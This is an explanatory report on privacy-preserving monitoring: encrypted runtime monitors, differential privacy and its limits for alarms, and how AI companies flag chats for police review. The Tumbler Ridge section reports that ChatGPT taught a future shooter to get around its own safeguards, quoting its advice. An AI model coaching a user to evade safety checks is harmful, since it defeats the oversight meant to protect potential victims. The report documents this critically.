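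Henzinger and colleagues define privacy by imagining a trusted go-between who receives the door data and the rule, and tells the inspector only the flag. The real protocol is private if the inspector cannot feasibly learn more from its messages than from the go-between.

### Garbling one gate

A computer can check the rule using a circuit of gates, each of which combines bits into a new bit. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If the building could hold at most one person of each type, a single AND gate could calculate the flag. One input would be 1 when nobody of type A is inside, and the other when someone of type B is inside. The rule is broken only when both are true.

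The owner can let the inspector evaluate this gate without revealing its inputs. The method is called garbled circuits and dates to work by the computer scientist Andrew Yao in the 1980s.

1. The owner generates six long random strings, called labels. L0 and L1 stand for the values 0 and 1 on the left input, R0 and R1 for those on the right input, and S0 and S1 for those on the output.
2. For each possible pair of inputs, the owner encrypts the correct output label, using the two input labels as keys.
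3. The owner shuffles the four encrypted labels and sends them to the inspector, together with the two labels for the actual inputs. The owner also reveals that S0 means 0 and S1 means 1.
4. The inspector tries the two input labels as keys on all four encrypted labels. Only one of them opens, and it contains the label for the flag.

| Nobody of type A inside | Someone of type B inside | Flag | What the owner encrypts | Keys needed |
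|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | S0 | L0 and R0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | S0 | L0 and R1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | S0 | L1 and R0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | S1 | L1 and R1 |

Suppose one person of each type is inside. The left input is 0 and the right input is 1, so the owner sends L0 and R1. The inspector opens the matching item, finds S0 and concludes that nobody has broken the rule. L0 is a random string that looks no different from L1, and the shuffling hides which row of the table the item came from. The inspector therefore cannot tell which of the three harmless situations applies.

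Henzinger and colleagues add a string of 100 ones to each output label before encrypting it, to show which item has been decrypted correctly. The wrong keys would produce this string by chance only about once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts.

In this tiny building, an inspector who sees a flag of 1 also learns exactly who is inside, because only one row of the table produces that flag. Encryption cannot hide what the inspector can infer from the flag itself. In a larger building, many different counts could produce the same flag.

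The full rule for ten doors, with 16-bit numbers, needs 7,127 gates. The output label of one gate becomes a key for the next, so the inspector can work through the whole circuit. The owner reveals what the labels mean only for the flag, and the inspector sees every other result as a random string.

### Carrying the count forward

A standard garbled circuit calculates a result once, but the building's monitor has to keep the two counts between rounds. At the end of a round, the inspector holds one label for each of the 32 bits that record the counts, but doesn't know whether a label means 0 or 1.

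When garbling the circuit for the next round, the owner reuses the same pairs of labels for the incoming counts, so the labels the inspector already holds work as keys in the new circuit. The owner chooses fresh labels for everything else, which prevents the inspector from comparing the door data from one round with the next.

The inspector chooses the starting counts and gets the matching labels for the first round through oblivious transfer, a procedure that provides one label from each pair without revealing to the owner which one. After this setup, the owner sends a single message per round, so the method can work on equipment that can only send data in one direction.

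### Keeping the rule secret too

An inspector may want to hide the rule as well, because people who know exactly what the inspector measures can aim for the measure instead of its purpose. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust where financial targets led to the neglect of patients.

If the rule is secret, the owner does not know how the gates connect, so the owner cannot reuse one gate's output label as the next gate's key. The inspector solves this with powers of large numbers. For a wire between two gates, the inspector picks a number *g* for the start and a secret power *t*, and sends the owner *g* and *gᵗ* without revealing that they belong together. The owner chooses a secret power *a* to represent the value 1, so the label at the start of the wire is *gᵃ* and the label at its end is (*gᵗ*)*ᵃ*. The owner uses a different power to represent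 0.

The inspector can turn the first label into the second by raising it to the power *t*, because (*gᵃ*)*ᵗ* = (*gᵗ*)*ᵃ*. A small example uses *g* = 2, *t* = 3 and *a* = 5, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The label at the start is 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. The inspector calculates 9³ = 729, which leaves 16. The owner gets the same label for the end of the wire by calculating 8⁵, without knowing that 8 came from 2.

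With numbers this small, the owner could easily find *t* by trial and error. Cryptographers assume that this is infeasible for suitable numbers of 1,024 bits or more. Every gate is also the same type, so the owner learns only how many gates the rule uses.

A secret rule creates a new privacy problem because the owner cannot check that it concerns safety. An inspector could make the flag show whether any type B staff are in the building, and with one-minute rounds would get 1,440 answers a day. The protocol limits the inspector to one bit per round but lets the inspector choose what question that bit answers. An independent body could approve the rule in advance, but the owner would still need proof that the inspector was using the approved version. Without that proof, an employer would struggle to show that the monitoring met the GDPR's necessity test.

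### Splitting the data among three computers

Calculating large powers for thousands of gates is slow. In *Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring*, Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this work by using secret sharing to divide the monitor among several computers. The owner splits each number into random-looking pieces, or shares, and sends one to each computer.

Suppose seven people of type A are inside. The owner wants three shares that add up to 7 modulo 256, meaning the total returns to 0 after 255. The owner picks 200 and 93 at random and calculates the last share as 226. The three add up to 519, and subtracting 256 twice leaves 7.

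The table follows the building from round 2 to round 3, when three people of type A leave.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Total modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A inside | 200 | 93 | 226 | 7 |
| B inside | 14 | 180 | 67 | 5 |
| Change in A | 50 | 120 | 83 | 253, meaning −3 |
| New A count | 250 | 213 | 53 | 4 |
| New A count minus B count | 236 | 33 | 242 | 255, meaning −1 |

Each computer adds and subtracts only the numbers in its own column. Nobody has to calculate the totals on the right. In this example, even pooling the shares from two computers would reveal nothing about the counts, because every possible count would fit some value of the missing share.

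The computers must still find out whether the difference is negative without revealing it. No single share is enough to determine this, so they turn their shares of the difference into shares of its binary digits. One method is to add a random number that none of them knows, reveal the sum, and then subtract the random number using shares of its digits. They can then compare the counts digit by digit and reveal only the flag.

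The computers keep their shares of the new counts for the next round, so none of them ever holds the state in readable form. All the monitoring computers have access to the rule, but the owner does not.

### Delays and missed violations

Karimi and colleagues used three monitoring computers and tested much larger buildings than the earlier study had. The table shows the time for one round.

| Rule | Garbled circuits with a secret rule | Secret sharing |
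|---|---|---|
| Building with 10 doors | 18.94 s | 0.070 s |
| Building with 100 doors | Not tested | 0.084 s |
| Building with 1,000 doors | Not tested | 0.177 s |
| Blood glucose limits | 0.24 s | 0.078 s |

For ten doors, secret sharing was about 270 times faster, but the settings differed. The garbled circuits need only one inspector and use 1,024-bit numbers. Henzinger and colleagues ran both sides on one laptop, so the messages did not cross a real network. The secret-sharing method needs three computers that do not all conspire, and random data prepared in advance. The two tests may also have used different blood glucose rules.

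The time a garbled circuit takes depends mainly on the size of the rule. The building rule needs 7,127 gates, while the blood glucose rule needs only 118. When Henzinger and colleagues added data from internal doors that the rule did not use, the time rose only slightly. The method therefore suits a simple rule about a large system, but the time rises steeply when longer numbers are used for greater security. A rule for detecting dangerous requests to an AI model would probably need a far larger circuit.

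A 19-second delay may be acceptable for an evacuation rule but would be too long for stopping a factory robot. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person covers 30 m in 19 seconds and 11 cm in 0.07 seconds.

A slow monitor can also fall further and further behind. If the building sent data every ten seconds and the monitor processed one round at a time, it would finish only 190 of the 360 rounds in the first hour. It would then need another 54 minutes to catch up, even if no new data arrived.

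Longer rounds could solve this, but the monitor would then miss some violations. The access system reports only total arrivals and departures, so the flag stays at 0 if the last type A employee steps out and returns before the round ends. If rounds last a minute, the monitor has a one-in-three chance of missing a 40-second violation that starts at a random moment.

Encryption delays the monitor's flags but does not make them less accurate. Except with negligible probability, the inspector gets the same flag that an ordinary monitor would give for the same rule and data. The detection and false alarm rates therefore stay the same, unlike when an organisation protects privacy by adding noise to the results.

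### Who learns the verdict

A verdict can go to the inspector, the person who supplied the data, or both. *Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Banno, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor whose verdict only the data's owner can read. For example, a patient's device encrypts blood glucose readings and sends them to a company's server. The server checks the readings against the company's secret rule without decrypting them, then returns an encrypted verdict that only the patient's device can decrypt.

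Homomorphic encryption makes such monitors possible because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. The server represents the rule as an automaton, a set of states with instructions for moving between them. For each encrypted bit, the server selects one of two encrypted results without learning which.

The encryption adds random noise to the data, and each calculation adds more. If the noise grew too large, the patient's device could no longer decrypt the answer, so the server has to reduce the noise from time to time. This step takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as a basic selection. Decryption removes the remaining noise, so it does not change the verdict.

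An earlier method had to work backwards from the last reading, so it could not give warnings while readings were still arriving. Banno and colleagues solved this by reversing the automaton or by processing the readings in short blocks. Their system kept up with commercial glucose sensors. But an automaton becomes very large when a rule involves counting. Henzinger and colleagues calculate that the building rule would need at least 2³² (about 4.3 billion) states, and estimate that one round would take ten hours.

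*Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Waga, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to rules that require arithmetic, such as those that combine a vehicle's distance and speed. Again, only the party that supplies the data learns whether a rule was broken.

That arrangement suits a patient who wants advice without giving a company medical data, but the server cannot call an ambulance because it can't read the warning. If the patient is unconscious, the device has to decrypt the warning and call for help by itself. For the office building, the arrangement would defeat the purpose of an outside inspection, since the owner could read the flag and hide a violation.

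*Monitoring in the Dark* (Koll, Hang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which both sides learn the result. The example is a local authority that monitors drone traffic. Flight data can reveal an operator's business, and an operator who knew the authority's rules might try to get round them. The two sides use garbled circuits to calculate a robustness score, which shows how well a flight satisfies a rule or how badly it breaks it.

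Suppose a drone must always stay at least 60 m above the ground. The score is the drone's lowest height minus 60. A flight with a lowest height of 64 m scores +4, and one that drops to 51 m scores −9.

The score reveals much more than a flag would. An authority that knows the limit is 60 can add 60 to the score to get the drone's lowest height. An operator who guesses that the rule sets a minimum height can subtract the score from the drone's lowest height to get the secret limit.

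The drone monitor was also slow. It took about a second to check ten measurements against a fairly simple rule, and Koll and colleagues consider it impractical for live monitoring beyond about 50 measurements. They think special hardware could make it much faster.

| Method and example | Who learns the result | What the result shows | Who must follow the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled circuits, office building | Inspector | One bit per round | Inspector and owner |
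| Secret sharing, office building | Inspector's computers and owner | One bit per round | Inspector's computers and owner |
| Homomorphic encryption, blood glucose | Patient | Whether the readings broke the rule | Company running the server |
| Garbled circuits, drones | Authority and operator | A score | Authority and operator |

### What the inspector has to trust

Most of these guarantees depend on both sides following the protocol, although either side may study the messages to learn what it can. Banno and colleagues also keep the company's rule secret from a patient who breaks the protocol, but they still assume that the company follows the protocol.

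This assumption is a serious weakness in an inspection, because a building owner with something to hide has a reason to cheat. In the garbled circuit, the owner could encrypt the label for "no violation" in all four rows of the final gate. The inspector would then receive "no violation" in every round, even when a rule had been broken.

If both sides know the rule and the starting counts, an honest owner could calculate the flag and send it without encryption. The version with a secret rule offers more, because the owner cannot calculate the flag or know which data to falsify, but the owner could still rig the final gate.

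Henzinger and colleagues say that protection against active cheating may require a lot of computation. They suggest a compromise that requires less, in which a cheat risks being caught in each round. If the risk were 5% per round, an owner who cheated in 100 rounds would have a 99.4% chance of being caught at least once.

Secret sharing also depends on the monitoring computers not colluding. Karimi and colleagues assume at least one honest computer in some passages and an honest majority in others. With three computers, the first assumption would allow two to collude, but the second would allow only one to be dishonest.

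Their experiments used the stricter assumption, with three computers of which at most one was corrupt. They used a form of secret sharing that hides a number as a point on a line. For example, the owner could hide the count 7 in the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and give the computers the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. One value fits any count, but two determine the line and reveal the 7. (The real method uses modular arithmetic.)

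The reported times therefore do not apply to a system that stays private when two of its three computers collude. If each computer independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.7%, compared with about 0.01% for all three. Separate organisations should run the computers, because one company running all three could combine the shares.

No protocol can correct false data from the sensors. If one person holds a door open for another, the access system may count only one of them, and the error stays in the hidden count. Suppose 200 type A staff leave each day and the system misses one departure in 1,000. After 25 working days, the monitor would count about five people who were not there, and up to five more contractors than the rule allows could enter without triggering the flag. The two sides could keep errors from accumulating by resetting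 the count each night when the building is empty.

These studies tested prototypes, not safety systems in use. They show that the calculations are feasible, but they do not show that inspectors prevent more accidents with an encrypted monitor than without one.

### Why a flag does not explain what went wrong

An inspector who sees a flag at 14:05 knows that the rule was broken, but not why. The last few type A staff may have gone to lunch, a group of contractors may have arrived early, or the counter at one door may have failed. Each problem needs a different solution. The inspector also cannot tell from the flag which door or people were involved, or whether the building was short of one trained person or twenty.

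To find the cause, the inspector must ask the owner for the original records. If the owner has deleted them, as European carmakers must do with data from their distraction warnings, nobody may be able to explain the violation. If the owner has kept them, the investigation will expose some of the data that the encryption protected. The owner could limit the exposure by keeping records only briefly and releasing only the hour around the violation. But every false alarm would also expose an hour of data, much as false alarms unmask residents in homes with filtered cameras.

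A long period without flags is also hard to interpret. The building may have had plenty of trained staff all year, or only the required minimum every afternoon. The counters may also have stopped working. The inspector cannot measure how many violations the monitor misses from flags alone, because that requires comparing the monitor's results with what happened in the building.

A score is more useful than a flag for finding faults before an accident. Engineers who test an aircraft's control software want to find the conditions in which it breaks a safety rule. If three test flights score +30, +12 and +3, they can see that their changes to the conditions are bringing the aircraft closer to the limit. A flag would show only that all three flights passed.

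*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) presents a faster way for a designer and an outside tester to calculate such scores without sharing the flight data or the rules. For a recording of 250 measurements, the final calculation took between 0.13 and 1.59 seconds, depending on the method and the type of rule. The two sides also had to prepare about 4.2 GB of data in advance. The method works only on complete recordings, so it cannot give live warnings.

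They also tried a simplified score that is positive when a flight obeys the rule and zero when it doesn't. In simulations of a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and an F-16 fighter, the search showed no statistically significant difference in how often it found a violation with the simplified score and with the ordinary one. But with only 100 trials of each combination, they could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

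The simplified score shows how close a system came to breaking the rule, but if the system did break it, the score shows only that a violation occurred. This suits engineers who are looking for a fault and can rerun the test with full data once they find one. It suits accident investigators less well because they cannot rerun the accident.

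## Adding noise to what a monitor reports

An encrypted monitor shows an inspector only its result, but the result can still expose someone. Finkbeiner and Scheerer (2026), in *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring*, give the example of a car-rental company that tracks how far each car travels so it can schedule maintenance. Even an average can reveal a renter's habits. If a car's ten-day average rises by 30 km in one day, the car went 300 km further that day than on the day that dropped out of the average.

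Finkbeiner and Scheerer built a tool that hides such details by adding random noise to a monitor's results. This works well for averages over many people. But if the noise must hide the emergency itself, no monitor can reliably raise an alarm about it.

### How much noise a result needs

Differential privacy limits how much one event, or one person's data, can change what a system publishes. Take two sets of records, *x* and *x′*, that differ in one event. A system *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

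Pr[*M*(*x*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) is in *S*].

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The factor e^ε is about 2.72 when ε is 1 and 1.11 when ε is 0.1. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper on the US census, explains the factor in terms of guessing. Suppose someone who knows everyone else's records tries to guess whether Jessie has cancer. Jessie's record can multiply the odds of a correct guess by at most e^ε. A guesser who starts with a 50% chance of being right could therefore reach 73% at ε = 1 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1.

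The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, Δ, which is the largest total change in the published numbers that changing one event can cause. A common choice is Laplace noise, which is usually small and occasionally large. Its average size equals its scale, *b*. The probability of noise *z* is proportional to e^(−|*z*|/*b*), so shifting the true result by Δ changes the probability of any published value by a factor of at most e^(Δ/*b*). Setting *b* = Δ/ε makes that factor e^ε, as the definition requires.

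### One rating in three averages

Finkbeiner and Scheerer illustrate this with a monitor that collects customer feedback. Each user gives a score from 1 (best) to 6 (worst) and a confidence value of −1, 0 or 1. The monitor combines them into a rating:

rating = 3 × (6 − score) + confidence + 1

The rating runs from 0 to 17. Every day the monitor averages the ratings from the last three days and publishes the lowest and highest averages so far.

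Changing one user's feedback can change a rating by up to 17. That rating enters three overlapping windows, so the sensitivity is 17 × 3 = 51. At ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 51, which would hide an average between 0 and 17. The error is much smaller if the monitor adds the noise to the sum of the ratings and then divides by the number of ratings. With 1,000 ratings in the window, the average is then off by about 0.05, but with ten it is off by about 5.

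The monitor has to add noise before the final step, because the lowest and highest averages carry over from day to day. One rating could affect them forever, so their sensitivity has no limit. Anything calculated from noisy numbers keeps the same protection, so the tool traces every route from the private inputs to the public results and adds noise at exactly one point on each.

The monitor could add noise to each rating or only to their sum. The table shows the typical error (standard deviation) in a three-day average at ε = 1, with noise of scale 17 on each rating or 51 on the sum.

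| Ratings in the window | Noise on each rating | Noise on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 72 |
| 9 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.72 |
| 900 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

Noise added separately to each input partly cancels out, but a single noise divided by 900 almost disappears. Finkbeiner and Scheerer found the same pattern in simulations. Adding noise to the inputs was most accurate when each time slot held one value, but it quickly became less accurate than the alternatives as the number of values per slot grew.

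Noise distorts the published minimum and maximum wherever it is added. The monitor keeps the lowest average it has ever calculated, so one large negative error stays in the record. Over time, the published minimum will tend to become too low and the published maximum too high.

### Why tree-based sums need less noise

A running total needs a different method because each new total includes all the earlier values. After 1,024 values, the first value has been counted in 1,024 totals. If the monitor added separate noise to each total, the scale of the noise would have to be 1,024 times the sensitivity of a single value.

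A tree-based sum groups the values into blocks of one, two, four, eight and so on, and adds noise to each block's sum only once. To publish the total of the first five values, the monitor adds the noisy sum of the first four to the noisy fifth value. For the first seven, it adds the noisy sums of blocks 1–4 and 5–6 to the noisy seventh value.

The blocks for 1,024 values come in 11 sizes, and each value belongs to one block of each size. The noise on each block therefore needs a scale of only 11 times the sensitivity. A total combines at most ten blocks, so its typical error is about 35 times that of noise scaled to a single value, instead of 1,024 times. A monitor that runs indefinitely has no largest block, so Finkbeiner and Scheerer give each larger size a smaller share of the total ε.

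Trees also help with sliding windows. For a four-second sum published every second, each value goes into three noisy numbers instead of four. This reduction is small, but it became substantial in the simulations as the windows grew longer.

### Crowded buses

Finkbeiner and Scheerer tested the tool on a system in which passengers rate how crowded their bus is, from 1 to 10. The monitor publishes an hourly average for each line that has more than five reports. They invented the data for three lines: a university bus that is busy for a short part of the day, a city bus that is busy throughout the day, and a night bus with far fewer passengers. They ran the monitor 1,500 times at ε = 1 to see how much the noise changed the results.

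During busy hours, the noisy averages closely matched the true ones. At night they varied more from run to run, though Finkbeiner and Scheerer still consider them close. Noise affects the average more when there are fewer passengers. As a rough calculation, if one report can change an hour's total by 9 points, noise of that scale shifts the average by about 0.09 points with 100 reports but by 1.5 points with six.

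The study shows that an average over many people can still be useful despite the noise. Because its reports were synthetic, it does not show how well real passengers' reports would measure crowding. The results are also least reliable when few people are around, which is a drawback for a safety monitor.

### What protecting one event leaves exposed

The tool protects only single events. Finkbeiner and Scheerer say it can hide one detour in the record of a person's car, but not the daily commute. For one event, a report can multiply the odds of a correct guess by at most e^ε, and each further event that differs multiplies that limit by e^ε again. At ε = 1, the limit is 2.72 for one unusual trip, but e^20, or about 485 million, for 20 trips to the same workplace, which is no protection.

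The tool also treats the timing of events as public and hides only their content. That may be acceptable for ratings, but if a sensor in a home sends a reading whenever someone moves, the times alone show when the resident gets up.

A reading can also be inferred from the readings around it. If a car's position is hidden at 8:05 but known at 8:04 and 8:06, the hidden position can be estimated closely. Finkbeiner and Scheerer suggest protecting several consecutive readings together, which requires more noise. Alternatively, a trusted monitor could condense each person's data into a single event before passing it to the monitor that adds noise. The noise would then protect all of that person's data, including their whole commute.

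### The limit for alarms

One of the rules Finkbeiner and Scheerer analysed with their tool raises fraud alarms, for example when more than half of a month's payments go to one recipient. They report the analysis time (7 milliseconds instead of 3) but not how many frauds the noisy alarm would catch.

The definition of differential privacy sets a limit on such alarms. Suppose a fall detector has to protect each movement in a woman's home. Compare two evenings whose records differ only in that she falls on one and drops into an armchair on the other. Let *S* be the result "alarm". The probability of an alarm after the fall is the detection rate, *D*, and the probability of an alarm after she sits down is the false alarm rate, *F*. Putting these into the definition gives

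*D* ≤ e^ε × *F*.

With ε = 1 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor can detect at most about 2.7% of falls.

| ε | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4.55 | 95% |

The same rule applies when there is no alarm, so 1 − *F* can be at most e^ε × (1 − *D*). *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) combines the two inequalities to find the smallest ε that allows a given accuracy. Detecting 95% of falls with 1% false alarms requires an ε of at least 4.55. At that setting, one event can multiply the odds of a correct guess by 95, which leaves very little privacy.

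The limit is worse for rare dangers. In the earlier example of a care service, 100 of 100,000 movements were falls and about one alarm in 22 was real. At ε = 1, an alarm can multiply the odds that a movement was a fall by at most 2.72, so no more than about one alarm in 370 could be real.

Better engineering cannot remove this limit, because the inequality holds for any sensor, software or type of noise, even if the sensor never makes a mistake. An alarm is useful only if it is much more likely after a fall than after a harmless movement, and differential privacy rules out a large difference between the two probabilities. Sending more reports doesn't help either. If ten reports about the same fall each use ε = 0.1, their privacy losses add up to 1, and the 2.7% limit applies to any decision based on all ten.

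*A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* (Wasserman and Zhou, 2008) proves that someone who sees data published with differential privacy can hardly do better than chance at testing whether a particular person's record is in it. The paper presents this limit as a reassurance, but a call centre trying to learn from a noisy signal whether a woman has fallen faces the same obstacle.

The limit matters much less when the danger involves many people. Suppose a station raises an alarm when 5,000 people are on a platform. Each person changes the count by one, so at ε = 1 the noise has a scale of one person and would exceed ten people only about once in 22,000 readings.

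A service can also avoid the limit by choosing who receives the noisy results. Finkbeiner and Scheerer trust the monitor and add noise to protect people from the public. A fall service could send exact alarms to its call centre and publish noisy monthly totals. The resident would have to trust the call centre, because the noise would not stop its staff from misusing what they learn.

### Less protection for unusual records

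Some researchers have instead weakened the definition of differential privacy to allow a system to single people out. Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, start from a similar limit on yes-or-no answers. If adding one record changes the correct answer, a differentially private system must be wrong at least 1/(1 + e^ε) of the time either with the record or without it. That is 27% at ε = 1 and 47.5% at ε = 0.1.

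Their alternative, sensitive privacy, gives the full guarantee of differential privacy only to "sensitive" records, which are those that are normal or would become normal if someone added or removed up to *k* records. Other records get less protection the more unusual they are. A record counts as anomalous if few others resemble it. In a set of 284,807 credit card transactions, the cut-off was 1,022 records within a set distance.

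The table compares the best differentially private method with the paper's own method at ε = 0.1. "Correct flags" is the share of flagged records that were anomalous.

| Data | Anomalies found, differential privacy | Anomalies found, sensitive privacy | Correct flags, differential privacy | Correct flags, sensitive privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 52.5% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Mammography | 52.5% | 99.8% | 2.1% | 20.0% |
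| Thyroid | 52.5% | 89.9% | 14.3% | 31.0% |

The credit card result for differential privacy is consistent with the alarm limit, even though the method found half the anomalies and flagged almost no normal transactions. The limit compares the method's answers with and without the same record in the data. When someone asks about an isolated transaction that is not in the data, the method wrongly reports an anomaly 47.5% of the time. The limit therefore allows it to report an anomaly up to 52.5% of the time (47.5% × e^0.1) when that transaction is in the data.

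Sensitive privacy clearly finds more anomalies, though four in five of its flags in the mammography data were wrong. The tests counted a record as anomalous if it met the mathematical rule, whether or not anyone had confirmed a fraud or a tumour, so they measure how much accuracy is lost by protecting privacy, not how many real dangers the method catches.

People with unusual data lose protection, whether or not they are in danger or have done anything wrong. A woman who has fallen would probably accept that loss in exchange for help. Someone who merely moves unusually would also lose privacy but get no benefit. A larger *k* protects more of these borderline cases but makes the system less accurate.

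### Protecting everyone except the targets

*Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (2016), by Kearns, Roth and colleagues, divides people by what they are instead of how unusual their data looks. An agency is searching for targets, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease. It can see who is in contact with whom, but has to investigate a person to learn whether they are a target. People who are not targets belong to a protected group, and the agency must not reveal their contacts.

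When an agency catches its targets, it can expose an innocent person it never names. Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* describes a hypothetical patient with a rare, stigmatised disease who has consulted both an uncle who specialises in it and a small-town doctor. If the police arrest both men for fraud related to the disease, neighbours may wonder what connects the two and guess that the patient has it.

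Under protected differential privacy, changing one protected person's contacts may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The agency starts with a known target and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of every new target it finds. This stage needs no noise, because the targets it finds depend only on links between targets, which the definition does not protect. When the agency finds no more targets this way, it counts how many contacts each remaining person shares with known targets, adds noise to the counts, and ranks people by the results. It then investigates them in that order until it finds a target in a new group.

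Privacy loss therefore grows with the number of separate groups found, not the number of people investigated. If each jump to a new group adds 0.05 to ε, finding four groups takes three jumps, which bring ε to 0.15 and multiply the risk to a protected person by at most about 1.16.

An earlier version of the paper, *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (2015), tested the search on networks of film actors and scientific co-authors, using computer-chosen targets. Over 200 runs, the noisy search found nearly as many targets as an ordinary search when most targets belonged to one large group. The noisy search fell further behind when the targets were spread over several groups, and both searches found few targets when all the groups were small. The limit on the risk multiplier stayed below 2 throughout.

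The method gives targets no privacy and does not hide whether anyone is a target. It works only if the investigations are secret, because interviewing someone's neighbours would reveal that the agency suspected that person. It also requires that being a target is a fixed fact about a person. Asif and colleagues point out that this requirement is not met when "anomalous" means "unlike the other records", because a list of who is protected would then reveal something about the data.

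The definition also leaves out the harm of being investigated. An agency that investigated the entire population would satisfy it perfectly, with ε = 0, since it would never need to look at anyone's contacts. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their method as a trade-off in which revealing less about innocent people's contacts means investigating more innocent people.

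## AI companies that report users' chats to the police

A company that runs a chatbot also has to find a few dangerous people among a great many harmless ones. Users type their plans, fears and fantasies into the chatbot, so the company doesn't need to study anyone's contacts. In 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, closed the account of a future mass shooter in Canada without telling the police. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported a woman in Florida, and sheriff's deputies arrested her.

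To help prevent an attack, the company has to judge whether a user is likely to hurt someone soon. The police then need to know who the user is, where to find them and, if possible, whom they are threatening. Nobody needs the name of a user whose messages are harmless, but software has to read everyone's messages to find the dangerous ones.

### How a chat reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT.

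1. Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, which sort text into categories such as "possible threat" and "harmless", and AI models that reason about a conversation.
2. A trained employee reads each flagged conversation, including the messages around the flagged one and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The employee can dismiss the case, find that the user broke the rules, or pass it on for closer review.
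3. If the user broke the rules seriously enough, OpenAI closes the account. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to block new ones. The user can appeal.
4. If there are signs of serious harm in the real world, staff investigate further and assess the risk against set criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

Software first scans every user's messages, without any person reading them. Reviewers who are strangers to the user then read the private conversations it flags, including those flagged by mistake. OpenAI limits what reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality, but does not specify whether they see the user's name. Reviewers would not usually need the name until they had decided to call the police.

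OpenAI treats suicide differently. In 2025, its *Helping people when they need it most* said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it detects acute distress, but shares only what they need to keep the teenager safe. In April 2026 it was also preparing to let adults name a trusted contact it could alert.

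### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account several times for breaking the company's rules on violence. Employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to ministers from two McGill University researchers. OpenAI closed the account and did not tell the police.

On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old user killed two family members at home and then five children and an educator at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the shooter then died by suicide.

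O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister to explain why the company had not referred the shooter to the police. Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral. O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public, despite having a system for recognising people it had banned.

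More data might have helped OpenAI link the two accounts. The company could have required every user to verify a phone number or identity document, or compared users' devices and networks. These methods all collect more data about ordinary users to recognise a few banned ones. A less intrusive version would store scrambled identifiers for banned users only and check each new account against that list. It would still fail if a banned user borrowed a phone or switched to another company's chatbot.

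Even if OpenAI had linked the accounts, it might not have told the police. It would presumably have closed the second account too, but under its June 2025 threshold it would have reported the user only if the new messages had shown a plan.

O'Leary wrote that, under its revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it discovered the account today. The messages are the same, so the different result comes from the new criteria, not from more data.

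Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have had about eight months to act, and might have visited the home, looked for weapons or arranged a psychiatric assessment. However, Mother Jones reports that local police already knew about other worrying behaviour. A referral from OpenAI would have let them consider the chats alongside that behaviour.

Closing the account may have made the shooter harder to monitor. It ended the conversations that OpenAI's software had already flagged, and the shooter's use of the second account went unnoticed.

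The shooter had also asked how to avoid detection. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that ChatGPT taught the shooter to get around its own safeguards. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes ChatGPT's advice: "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it." Scanning more messages helps little if users have learned to make them look harmless, although a request for help evading safeguards is itself a warning sign.

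### From planning to risk

OpenAI has loosened its threshold for reporting users to the police since June 2025. O'Leary wrote that the new criteria account for users who may be about to commit an attack even though they never discuss its target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. In 2025, OpenAI said that it "may" refer imminent threats to the police, but in its April 2026 policy it says that it notifies them.

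Loosening the threshold from planning to risk also exposes more of each flagged user's life to reviewers, even if the software flags no more people. A reviewer can find a plan in the text of a chat, but judging risk means predicting what the user will do, which requires reading more of their conversations and considering their mood, their grievances and how both have changed.

OpenAI promised Canada a direct contact point for its police and a regular review of the settings that determine when its software flags violence. On 30 October 2026, it announced measures that don't involve the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks. When a user's recent chats contain warning signs, it will be more cautious with information that could be misused. It will also be able to end conversations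 in which someone fixates on violence.

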